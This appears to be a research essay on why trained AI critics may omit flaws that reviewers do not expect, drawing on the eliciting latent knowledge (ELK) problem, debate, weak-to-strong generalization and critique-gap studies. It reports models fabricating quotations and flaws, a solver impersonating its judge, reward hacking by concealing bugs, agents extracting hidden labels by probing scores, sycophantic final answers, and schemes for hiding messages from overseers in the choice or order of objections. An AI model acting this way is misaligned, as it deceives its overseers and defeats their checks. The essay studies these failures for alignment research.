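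In this game, no reviewer's opinion decides whether a step is wrong. The range of flaws is still limited because the model that plants them first chooses from five predefined types of error. Models can also plant flaws that are too easy. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a bug that rests on a basic misunderstanding of absolute value. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), experts annotated flawed solutions and rewrote some of them, partly hoping to cover errors that adversarial training would miss. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) extends the game to fabricated statements, for which developers have no ready-made checker.

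Planted flaws should also include missing information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into psychology papers, and the seven that no AI system caught were all deletions.

Developers must also decide what to pay a critic that says it found nothing. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, gave models Python functions, half of which contained a planted bug. A model earned r if it called a function buggy and supplied an input that made it fail, which a program could confirm. It earned b for calling the function correct, without any check. On a buggy function, the unchecked answer conceals the flaw and always pays. If a share p of the model's counterexamples work, looking for the bug pays better on average only when

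p r / b > 1.

One of their code models started with p = 0.735, so the reward for a confirmed bug had to be more than about 1.36 times the reward for the unchecked answer. Across all their tasks, no run that started above the threshold ended with the model almost always giving the unchecked answer when that answer was wrong. But setting the reward for bugs too high relative to the other reward could lead models to invent flaws rather than omit them. When p r / b was 3, two code models called about half of the correct functions buggy.

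Bottman and Oblomkov also tried rewarding reports at random, at a rate equal to the model's initial success rate. They compared this with a real checker on a logic task, slightly below the threshold. All four runs with the checker recovered after an early decline, and all four with random rewards collapsed, because only the checker rewarded the model for getting better. Reviewers who approve objections they can't check are closer to the random reward. After a collapse on this task, a probe fitted before training could still read the truth from the model's internal activity, so the model still represented the truth it had stopped reporting.

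### Critics in use

OpenAI's successor to CriticGPT shows how the needs of users can also shape what a critic leaves out. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, trained a reviewer that could run code and read a whole project, and this made it both catch more critical bugs and raise fewer false alarms. They deliberately accepted that it would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a noisy tool. They wanted comments that maximise

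P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm,

where each C is a benefit or cost to the user. By October 2025 the system was reviewing more than 100,000 external code changes a day. Within OpenAI, 52.7% of its comments led the author to change the code.

The effort of verification counts against obscure flaws even when the critic is confident in them. Suppose a false alarm carries a penalty of 2. A comment that is 90% likely to be right, would save 10 if right, and takes 12 to verify has a value of −3.2. A comment that is 60% likely to be right, would save 5 if right, and takes 1 to verify has a value of 1.2. Leaving out the first comment is reasonable for routine code, but much less so for an alignment proposal.

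Trębacz and colleagues measured how many bugs the reviewer found among those people had already confirmed. They acknowledge that this test can't show whether new findings are correct. A critic that found only the kinds of bug people recognise could therefore score well on it.

The same problem arises for critics of research papers that are trained on the contents of reviews. *PaperCritic* (2026) rewards a critic for making sound, substantive points and for covering a reference set of review points. Precision, the share of the critic's points that were good, fell sharply without the soundness reward, and the share of reference points it found fell sharply without the part of the reward that matched its points to the reference set. If the reference points come from human reviews, the coverage reward again favors expected flaws. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) uses a reward that checks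 the factual basis of arguments. This should discourage false objections, but a factually accurate critique can still leave out the worst flaw.

### Helping reviewers understand more

AI assistants might let people plant subtler flaws and follow more difficult objections. Christiano and colleagues consider a version in which assistants help people form hypotheses, run experiments and learn new ideas. The human operator then uses this knowledge to tamper with the vault in ways they couldn't have devised before. A reporter that simulates people as they were before this help would get those cases wrong and lose reward.

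Their counterexample is that training a network may be a cheaper way to gain knowledge than anything resembling human science. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might cost far more to train. Similarly, a critic could learn facts about neural networks that its developers couldn't afford to have explained to them. A human simulator would then only need to predict the labels given by the best-informed reviewers the developers could afford. It would match every label and still leave out what those reviewers couldn't learn.

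Christiano and colleagues go further with imitative generalization, a speculative method that searches for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them make the best predictions. People then adopt that change without having to reach it through ordinary science. But in the worst case, the best picture contains nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", so people cannot use it to answer the original question. Reviewers in this position might predict experimental results extremely well but be unable to say whether a model was deceiving anyone.

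These arguments assume that the assistants are honest, which is a strong assumption when the assistant is itself a critic. CriticGPT was one such assistant, and contractors wrote more comprehensive critiques with its help than they did alone. In another test, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated flawless, and people re-examined the cases where it reported a problem. In 24% of those cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor reviewed such data without a critique, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

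Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often kept or deleted its comments, but less often added their own. This editing works fairly well against invented flaws, which a person can delete, but less well against omissions. Critiques also brought no significant improvement when contractors had twenty minutes to choose between a passing and a failing solution to a difficult programming problem. The critics couldn't find the bugs either, so the cause was incapacity rather than human simulation.

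### Debate

In a debate, a second model answers the critic and a judge decides who is right. Suppose the critic objects that the probe proposal's thousand statements are too few. The second model can point to the data showing that accuracy levelled off at four hundred. The critic then gets no reward for the false objection, even though the judge had expected it.

If the critic doesn't mention the missing full stops, the defender has no reason to either, so the judge reads a debate about sample sizes and never learns about the punctuation. A second critic could earn a reward for naming what the first one missed, but only if the judge accepted the point. Debate gives a critic some reason to reveal an unexpected flaw, because that may be the only way to defeat a proposal with no obvious weaknesses. But the critic loses that reason if it can win with a more familiar objection, or if the judge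 can't follow the unfamiliar one.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts about little-known scientific and technological developments, choosing participants so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. After Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, the share of correct judgements rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve. Weaker AI judges had mixed results. These debates did not involve training, and the researchers always assigned one debater to defend the true statement. When a critic reviewing an alignment proposal leaves out a flaw, nobody has been assigned to point it out.

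Training debaters can also make judges more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found a gain of 4 percentage points in a reading-comprehension experiment. It found no such gain from training a single adviser to persuade the judge, a setup that resembles training a critic on approval.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind report the most detailed recent results in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained one model both to solve mathematical problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker model judged the solutions without being given the right answers. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes that favoured it, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, even writing comments that impersonated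 the judge, and accuracy fell after a peak of 72.6%. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training directly on the right answers gave 77.3%.

The critic did not become especially honest. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because conceding lost reward. It learned to point out steps that the solver really had skipped, but also to quibble about the wording of the question. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic fabricated quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem.

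Letting the solver reply partly made up for the weaker judge. The judge's verdicts stayed more accurate during training, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. This supports the idea that an opponent can limit the damage from false objections. In preliminary experiments with the stronger judge, a reply brought no advantage. In the weak-judge experiment, both sides also used bold type, capital letters and other persuasive tricks, so the effect may not come entirely from reasoned rebuttal.

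In early experiments without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. For alignment proposals, a limit that short could rule out the objections that reviewers find hardest to anticipate.

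In two further experiments, the researchers used the right answers to train the critic. In the first, they rewarded it for reaching the correct verdict on each solution itself, and it learned to tell right answers from wrong ones reasonably well. In the second, they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or gave noisy feedback. A critic trained this second way could have the right verdict and still receive little reward for arguing for it.

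Judges also need a certain level of ability to benefit from debate. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate improved on a single adviser in code, logic and mathematics, but only for judges above a capability threshold. Some judges that didn't benefit summarised the critic's reasoning instead of engaging with it. Christiano and colleagues concluded that even if debate worked as intended, it wouldn't solve the problem for flaws that people can't understand at all. The critic could still simulate the best verdict that people could reach after hearing both sides.

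### Experiments whose outcome nobody knew

A developer could also reward the critic for correctly predicting the result of an experiment that nobody has run. The critic might predict that Pfau's transformer will learn the planning task once it has a better positional encoding, and the developer would make the change and test the prediction. The reward depends on the result, so the critic gains nothing by copying a reviewer's mistaken guess.

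If the critic gives a probability q that a finding will disappear in a new experiment, its reward could be 1 − (q − y)², where y is 1 if the finding disappears and 0 if it doesn't. For a critic whose own probability is p, the average reward it expects is

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

The critic's expected score is highest when the probability it reports, q, equals its own estimate, p. Suppose the critic estimates a 90% chance that the finding will disappear and reviewers estimate 20%. Its expected score is 0.91 if it reports its own estimate and 0.42 if it reports theirs. The two answers score the same when the reviewers' estimate matches the critic's, so the most useful experiments for training are those where reviewers are likely to be wrong.

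Work on code comes closest to this. *ExecuCritic* (2026) ties a critic's reward to what happens when a program runs. This reduced the remaining errors in all seven categories tested, by up to 34% for faulty imports and calls to other software. *ExecuCritic* reports no sign of the critic cheating, plausibly because a persuasive critique couldn't change the result of running the code. But the method requires every training example to have a test that a computer can run.

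Rewarding a critique for its consequences isn't enough if someone judges those consequences by eye. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) had a model revise its answers in response to critiques, and rewarded each critique by how often a judge model preferred the revision. This raised one small critic's preference score to 81.1%, compared with 72.3% after training on direct preferences between critiques. An expected objection could still earn a high reward, because asking for more data would make the revised probe proposal look more rigorous without fixing the punctuation.

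Even with a real experiment, somebody has to choose what to test. Reviewers may never think of varying the full stops, while a critic that chooses its own tests can propose ones that are sure to succeed but prove little, such as showing that a probe fails when half its training labels are wrong. Reviewers then have to decide which tests matter, so their expectations influence the reward again. Developers could run a random sample of the critic's proposals to give unfamiliar ideas a chance, although replicating large experiments would be expensive. A rerun can also fail because of a mistake in the new code, and the critic would then be rewarded for a false objection.

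Like the SmartVault's predictor, a critic trained only to predict outcomes also isn't rewarded for revealing what it has learned about their cause. It might correctly predict that a finding won't replicate and then give the reviewers the explanation they expect. To reward the explanation as well, the developer would have to test it separately. For example, if the critic attributes the result to the full stops, the developer can test that by restoring only the full stops.

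Training on known answers works for claims that make a definite prediction people can test now. Many objections to alignment proposals don't, including doubts about whether an oversight plan will hold for much more capable models. Developers can test the plan on a smaller model, but whether the result carries over is still a matter of opinion. An experiment also can't settle whether a definition of deception covers the cases that matter, although a critic could support an objection to the definition with a concrete case it gets wrong. If the only decisive test is to deploy the system, the result comes too late to train the critic that should have warned about the flaw.

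| Remedy | False flaws that reviewers expect | Detected flaws that reviewers don't expect |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | The critic loses reward only if the scorer can tell that an extra objection is false. | The critic has a reason to report the kinds that a person or another model could plant. |
| AI assistants for reviewers | Reviewers can recognise more of them as false. | Reviewers can accept more of them, but may miss any that the assistants omit or can't explain. |
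| Debate | An opponent can rebut them if the judge is able to follow the argument. | The opponent has no reason to raise them, and the critic gains only if it can convince the judge. |
| Experiments with unknown outcomes | The critic loses reward when a relevant test contradicts them. | The critic has a reason to report those that someone can test, but not most conceptual ones. |

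## If both kinds of critic score equally well, which would training produce?

If developers remove every mistake from a critic's training data and use only proposals that the reviewers fully understand, a direct translator and a human simulator get the same score. They would still write different critiques of a proposal that no reviewer fully understands.

The outcome depends on the training process's inductive bias, its tendency to find some solutions rather than others. The standard way to train a network is gradient descent, which adjusts the network in small steps that reduce its loss. Christiano and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious which of the two gradient descent would find. One known bias is towards simplicity. Harris and colleagues point to experiments in which networks learned simpler functions earlier in training. So it matters which critic is simpler for a network to learn.

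### Which critic is simpler?

A model that has already worked out what is wrong with a proposal only has to put it into words. A human simulator also has to work out how reviewers would judge the proposal. In the SmartVault example, the human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, including how people's concepts relate to one another, while the direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms.

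But those definitions could be long. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that models the world in terms of low-level physics and a person who asks how many people are in the room. The translation has to go from fields to atoms, then to molecules, solid objects and people. Each extra layer makes the translation longer, while a model of human reasoning stays the same size. Suppose, for illustration, that a model of the reviewers takes 100 units to describe and each layer of translation takes 30. The direct translator is then simpler with three layers (90 units) but not with four (120 units).

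Language models also start with much of the human simulator already in place. Pretraining, their first stage of training, rewarded them for predicting what writers would say next in huge numbers of reviews and arguments. A critic built on such a model may therefore have to learn far less to simulate reviewers than the simplicity argument assumes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, expected future models to predict people very well and warned that models trained on human supervision might therefore just imitate it.

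The same training text also taught these models about flaws, so both kinds of critic may be easy to learn when the flaws are familiar. The human simulator's advantage should be greatest for flaws that people have rarely described.

### Penalties that might break the tie

Developers can try to influence the outcome by adding a penalty to the loss:

total loss = error on the training data + λ × penalty,

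where λ sets how much the penalty counts. If two critics make equal errors, the one with the lower penalty wins. Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would always be higher for the human simulator, but they found a possible way around each one.

| What the penalty discourages | Why it might favour the direct translator | How a human simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The direct translator doesn't need a whole model of human reasoning. | Translation is more complex if the model's concepts are far from human ones. |
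| Computation time | The direct translator can reuse analysis that the model has already done. | Predicting people may take little work on the training examples. |
| Reliance on the model's later calculations | The model may establish what happened before it predicts what people will see. | The model may establish what people will believe even earlier. |
| Working with many different models | A translation fits only one model's concepts. | The simulator can check which model it is attached to and give nonsense answers with any other. |
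| Inconsistency between cases | Honest answers describe the same world, so they should fit together. | The simulator can learn to pass whatever consistency checks people apply. |

The third penalty fails when a robber tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering has succeeded, the predictor can already predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but it has not yet computed whether the theft takes place. A reporter trained to answer early could therefore report that the diamond is safe.

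Consistency checks look more promising. Reviewers could compare an AI's critiques of two nearly identical papers whose flaw is obvious in only one. A human simulator could be detected if it criticised only that one. Christiano and colleagues thought a simulator could probably learn to avoid such contradictions, but they called their argument far from watertight. Some check might still make honest answers by far the easiest way to stay consistent.

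In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for further ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. Prizes went to proposals that overcame the counterexamples ARC had already listed. ARC then described new counterexamples to the main families of proposals.

One prizewinning idea was to train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors. Direct translation might be easiest for the first predictor, and each later reporter would need only a small update to stay honest. But a stronger predictor may learn an entirely new way to predict, and simulating people may be the easiest way for the reporter to handle that part. A critic trained this way could honestly report the flaws it finds by familiar reasoning but still simulate its reviewers on the rest.

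These counterexamples rule out a guarantee of honesty, but they don't show that training would usually produce a human simulator.

### Rewarding varied critiques

Suppose a developer notices that a critic makes the same complaint about every paper, and decides to reward variety. The critic is given a batch of probe proposals that look alike to reviewers but have different hidden flaws. Half have the missing full stops, a quarter contain duplicated statements, an eighth have wrong labels, and an eighth test the probe on its own training data. A human simulator that always complains about the sample size earns nothing for variety, whereas a direct translator names the real flaw each time, so its complaints vary.

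One measure of variety is entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of critiques that name a particular flaw. The direct translator scores 1.75 bits. But another human simulator could keep a list of eight objections that reviewers would find plausible for any such proposal, and pick one at random. It would score 3 bits and beat the direct translator. On proposals that the reviewers understand, it would still give the expected critique, so it would lose nothing there.

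The developer could instead reward critiques that change when the critic's internal analysis changes. The simulator can also earn this reward by using that analysis as a random seed, a number that determines which objection it picks. The critique then depends on the analysis without describing it. The Alignment Research Center gave this counterexample for reporters in the SmartVault. Rewarding novelty has a similar weakness, since the simulator could list unusual objections that reviewers would still accept.

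Some prizewinners proposed rewarding answers that help a second AI with a task, such as predicting the first model's internal activity. Objections simply chosen at random would be of little use to it. But a critic could give reviewers five plausible objections unrelated to the real flaw and hide useful information for the second AI in their order. Five objections can appear in 120 orders, enough to convey almost 7 bits. If the developer shuffled the list, the critic could still send a message through its choice of objections. There are 15,504 ways to choose five from a list of twenty, enough for nearly 14 bits.

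ARC considered the possibility of this harder kind of hidden message a substantial extra assumption, because encoding information in answers that also have to be consistent may take too much computation. The reward might therefore work in practice, though it offers no guarantee.

### Strong models with weak teachers

Burns and colleagues tested a related question by using small language models in place of human supervisors. They trained a weak model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did imperfectly. They then trained a much stronger model on those labels and measured

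performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where "student" and "teacher" are the two models' scores and the ceiling is what the strong model scores after training on correct labels.

With a teacher at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on 22 language tasks. When models had to predict which chatbot responses people preferred, they usually recovered only about 10%. The researchers also added a confidence loss to training, which reinforces the student's own predictions even when they contradict the labels. For the weakest teacher and strongest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

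Copying the teacher's errors would have reduced these students' training loss, so their case was harder than one in which both behaviors score equally. They did copy some errors. Students' rate of agreement with their teacher was often higher than the teacher's accuracy, and many students got worse as training went on. Stopping at the best point would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that point required the correct answers. Yet larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. This is encouraging for the prospect of training a direct translator, because if students simply tended to imitate, the more capable ones should have imitated better.

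The kind of error also mattered. In a small experiment, Burns and colleagues set up a student that could reproduce the teacher's judgements exactly, and it hardly improved on the teacher. When they replaced those labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, the student did much better. In another test, they added the teacher's verdict to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and even with the confidence loss it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046.

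A critic of alignment proposals probably falls between these cases. Its prompt doesn't include the reviewers' verdict, but the critic has had far more practice at predicting people than GPT-4 had at predicting GPT-2. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may have made their results look too good.

They also tried training on correct labels for easy examples only, which is closer to a true tie. Models trained on easy chess puzzles improved on the test set as a whole, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before, or slightly worse. Large models trained on easy language tasks often did well on the full range of difficulty. Training on correct answers to easy questions can therefore help with harder ones, but not reliably.

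### What later experiments found

Several newer methods use few or no labels and try to bring out what a model already represents, but they can easily bring out the wrong thing. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels that are consistent and help predict one another. The method did no better than chance when the hidden rule was to prefer poems that mention the sun, because nothing in the model's representation of a good poem indicated that rule.

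Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested elicitation methods on data where something else stands out more than the truth. In one test, models chose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem. When the prompt included a character agreeing with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. On a set of political claims, nearly every method sorted the claims by political leaning, even when the model was prompted to judge whether they were true. Training on easy, correctly labelled examples didn't reliably prevent these failures. The reviewers' opinion could similarly distract a critic from the truth.

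The methods also assigned about as much confidence to political value judgements as to arithmetic, which would be a problem if they were used on conceptual objections to alignment proposals. Canavan and colleagues did not test training by a weak teacher, so their results don't directly contradict those of Burns and colleagues.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger gains when teacher and student were closer in size. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective, and warns that too much training makes the student fit its teacher's errors. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) stresses checking whether the strong model can already answer a question before trying to improve its supervision.

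Harris and colleagues tried something close to another idea from the ARC contest. They labelled each training example with a description of the evaluator, then asked the model to answer for a better evaluator than any it had seen. In their experiment with one-digit sums, the labels described how readily an evaluator rewarded agreement with a user's wrong answer. When the label described an evaluator who never rewarded such agreement, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training. But three of the nine training runs didn't produce this improvement.

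A developer could similarly label critiques by how long the reviewer had worked on them, then ask the model for a critique from a reviewer with unlimited time. ARC worried that the model would learn to predict what each kind of evaluator says, and would behave badly when asked about a kind that could never have supplied data.

AI agents, including the nine copies of Claude that recovered 0.97 of the gap, have also made progress on training with weak teachers. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes several methods the agents found. One, which recovered 0.93 of the gap, searched the strong model's internal activity for a pattern that separated contradictory answers. It gave more weight to the teacher's labels that matched this pattern, then rewarded the student for giving the same verdict when two responses swapped places. Another learned to predict when the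 teacher was likely to be wrong. The best method also worked on mathematics and code, but a second method failed on code.

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see how well they scored against the correct labels. Some worked out individual labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Nobody has correct labels for flaws that reviewers can't recognise. The agents' main task was to predict preferences between chat responses, so good predictions of what people like would have counted as success.

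In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents found training methods that reduced ten known problems. The best methods beat one-shot ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Similar agents might find ways to reduce human simulation too, if developers could build a good benchmark for it.

### Does a critic have one true view to report?

The choice between a direct translator and a human simulator assumes that a model has its own view of a proposal, separate from its prediction of what the audience thinks. Current language models may not work like that. They first learned to predict text from many writers, and later training taught them to write as one character, the assistant. That character can draw on much of what the model has learned, but there may be no single place where the model's own opinion is stored.

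In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found evidence on both sides. They trained a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones using the internal activity of Gemma 3, a Google language model. They then had Gemma process a scripted conversation in which an AI described the power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. By the end, the classifier was labeling true answers on that topic false and false answers true, though it still sorted basic science questions mostly correctly. In another script, two AIs argued about whether they were conscious, and Gemma's representation swung back and forth with the argument. A script presented as a science fiction story had a much weaker effect.

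Gemma therefore seems to have a fairly stable view of basic facts, but its apparent view of the topic being discussed can depend on the role it is playing. The classifier may have tracked what the character would say instead of what the model took to be true. Lampinen and colleagues tried to rule out the simplest version of this problem by including conversations in the classifier's training data in which the model had to give the opposite of the right answer.

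If critics are similar, one might notice the missing full stops when playing a hostile reviewer but not when helping the probe's designers. Whether it had "detected" the flaw would then depend on the conversation. Training it to give the same answer in both settings would make it settle on one view, but that could be the view the reviewers already held.

An experiment could compare these possibilities by training critics of several sizes only on proposals that their reviewers fully understood, then testing them on planted flaws that those reviewers had missed. The results would support the direct translator if larger critics reported more of these flaws even as they became better at predicting the reviewers. They would favour the human simulator if larger critics could use the flaws to predict experimental results but increasingly left them out of their critiques. If both the predictions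 and the critiques changed with the role in the prompt, that would count against the assumption of a single view. Burns and colleagues suggested making their own experiments more realistic by having third-graders supervise the strongest models.

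## Is there evidence that models detect flaws they do not report?

Several experiments show that models leave out flaws they can name when asked in a different way, but the reason is much less clear. A critic may leave out a flaw because its reviewers wouldn't expect it, but it may also have failed to look for the flaw in that setting, or have only a vague sense that something is wrong. The experiments so far have used summaries, puzzles, court cases, medical rules and ordinary machine learning papers, but not alignment proposals.

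### OpenAI's summarisation study

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI compared how well a model can tell that an answer is flawed with how well it can state the flaw. Their main task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Human labellers wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries about some 2,000 stories, encyclopedia entries and web articles. They also critiqued summaries written by models. For example, when one summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, the labeller pointed out that the setting was a video game.

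Saunders and colleagues trained each model to do several jobs: write a summary, say whether a summary contained any flaws, write a critique, and say whether a critique was valid and helpful. Because one model did all of these, they expected that any mistake it "knew about" when writing summaries would also be available to it when writing critiques. The models were trained only to imitate people, and the researchers acknowledge that such a model is unlikely to write a critique that no labeller would have written.

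The critiques were still useful. Labellers who saw eight of them while looking for flaws found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone. To check that labellers weren't just accepting bad objections, the researchers had others write misleading summaries, each with a serious flaw that was hard to spot, and record the flaw. Labellers found these planted flaws 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. The writers of the misleading summaries judged similar shares of the labellers' critiques valid, 73% of those written without help and 71% of those written with it. With help, the number of valid critiques about other flaws rose only from 0.18 to 0.24 per summary, within the margin of error.

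### How the gap works

Saunders and colleagues put three abilities on the same scale by using each one to choose between two answers to the same question:

- **Generation** is the baseline. It is the average quality of a single answer from the model.
- **Discrimination** is the quality of the answer that the model considers less likely to contain a flaw.
- **Critique** is the quality of the answer that comes off better after the model has criticised both. A person judges how valid and severe each critique is, or a program does so if the task is a puzzle.

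The discriminator-critique gap is the discrimination score minus the critique score. Suppose a model attempts each of 100 puzzles twice and is right 60% of the time. If its attempts are independent, both will be right on about 36 puzzles, both wrong on about 16, and exactly one right on about 48. Choosing between the two attempts matters only for those 48 puzzles.

Say that discrimination picks the right attempt on 36 of them. The selected answers are then right on 36 + 36 = 72 puzzles. Now say that the critic names a real error on only 12 of the 48. The other 36 come down to a coin toss, which gives the right attempt 18 times. Selection by critique is therefore right on 36 + 12 + 18 = 66 puzzles, and the gap is 6 percentage points. The researchers often reported a win rate against the model's ordinary answers instead, which for puzzles is

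(1 + accuracy − generation accuracy) / 2.

This gives 0.56 for discrimination and 0.53 for critique, so the same gap appears as 0.03.

| Task | What a critique had to name | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising one aspect of a text | A flaw that a person would accept | Positive |
| 3-SAT, a puzzle about making every clause of a logical formula true | A clause that the answer leaves false | Positive |
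| Adding two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| Multiple-choice reading comprehension | A wrongly answered question and its correct answer | Negative |

On summaries, the gap between detecting flaws and reporting them stayed roughly constant across model sizes. As models grew, the gap may have narrowed on most of the puzzles, but it widened on reading comprehension. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) concluded that the models know about some problems that they "can't or don't articulate".

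A model might fail to report some of the flaws it detects and still have a zero or negative gap, because the checker helps the critic but not the discriminator. The critic can guess which digit is wrong, and the checker will reveal whether the guess was right. This advantage makes the measured gap smaller.

### Does the gap show hidden knowledge?

A model may pick the better answer without identifying what is wrong with the other one. Saunders and colleagues suggest that their discriminator might have learned that summaries in a particular labeller's writing style tended to have more flaws.

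Newer models also give verdicts that don't reliably reflect the flaws in a text. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in answers and had two models revise them. They then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose the better of two revisions, only one of which had fixed the error. It chose the corrected version in 80.9% of pairs written by the smaller model, but in only 54.6% of pairs written by the larger one. Otherwise it preferred the uncorrected version or called a tie. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think Gemini was rewarding general changes of style.

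A bigger problem is that the summarisation study relied on human labels. The discriminator learned to predict whether labellers would find a flaw, and labellers also decided which summaries were better. The discriminator could therefore have been a human simulator itself, and the gap on summaries could consist entirely of flaws that people noticed. This measurement could hardly capture flaws that the model detected but the labellers missed.

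Saunders and colleagues discuss a case where a discriminator trained on human labels would miss a flaw that a critic might report. Suppose there is a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. Human labels would train the discriminator to treat code containing it as fine. But a critic might still point it out if it could predict that people could confirm the problem after reading about it.

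One of their smaller experiments did not rely on labellers to notice flaws. The researchers took pairs of summaries by the same labeller, one honest and one deliberately misleading, and tested how well the model could pick the honest one. The model did better by giving a yes-or-no judgement of each summary than by writing critiques, even when it could write many critiques and use the one it rated most helpful. Since both summaries had the same author, the model couldn't have succeeded just by recognising a careless labeller. But misleading summaries may differ in style from honest ones, and the model may have rated trivial critiques as more helpful than serious ones.

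The 3-SAT result points to another explanation, one that could apply even to an honest critic. A program supplied both the labels and the example critiques for this puzzle, so training contained no human opinions for the critic to copy, yet the gap was still positive. The model could apparently detect that an answer was wrong more reliably than it could find the false clause. Similarly, people can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but may struggle to explain how. Saunders and colleagues say that their approach doesn't address problems a model cannot put into words, and that the gap might stay large for this reason.

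### Right verdicts without the right reasons

Newer studies compare a judge's verdict with the reason it gives. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, gave seven models pairs of answers in which one answer contained a planted error. Each model chose the answer it judged better and explained why, and another model checked whether the explanation identified the error. On a set of hard pairs, 92% of Claude Haiku 4.5's correct verdicts came with the right reason, compared with 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The estimates are very rough, with a 95% interval for Gemini of 11% to 78%. The checker also rejected some good explanations, mostly when the planted error was an omission.

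Lucky guesses can produce the same pattern. Suppose a judge identifies the error in 60 of 100 pairs and guesses on the rest. It will get about 80 verdicts right and be unable to name the error in a quarter of those, even though it reports every error it finds.

Models can also name a flaw and then give a final answer that ignores it. In *CausalT5k* (2026), five models named the flaw in a piece of causal reasoning 77–91% of the time, but went on to ignore it in roughly half of all cases. A model's verdict is therefore a poor guide to which flaws it has detected. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses a stricter test for judges looking for outdated documents, giving credit only if the judge says that a newer document has replaced the old one. A complaint about the content shows only that the judge noticed something was wrong.

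A model can also write a flaw down and then drop it from the final review. Parsa and Rezaei (2026), in *More Than Mimicking Reviewers*, had a system generate hundreds of possible concerns about machine learning papers and then compress them into a short report. A pool of 256 concerns covered 79.3% of the issues that human reviewers had raised, weighted by seriousness. A selector with access to the human reviews could keep all of that coverage in 32 concerns, while selectors given only the paper retained 40–44%.

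This shows that a model's report can omit much of what is in its notes, but a system can list 256 concerns without judging all of them to be valid. Human reviewers had also raised the omitted concerns, so a human simulator would have tended to keep them.

### What the private reasoning contains

Researchers can also search a model's written reasoning for flaws that its answer leaves out. In an example from *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026), GPT-5.1 was counting the integers whose square is below 50. Its reasoning reached the correct count of 15 and identified the user's hint of 7 as wrong, but its final answer was 7. This is a single case, and it looks more like flattery than human simulation because the user had suggested the wrong answer.

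Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested the question on a much larger scale. One of their fabricated claims reported a customer retention rate of about 75% among 2,400 customers, with a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. The real interval would be about

2 × 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.5 the claim alone and asked for a statistical review, it identified this exact problem every time.

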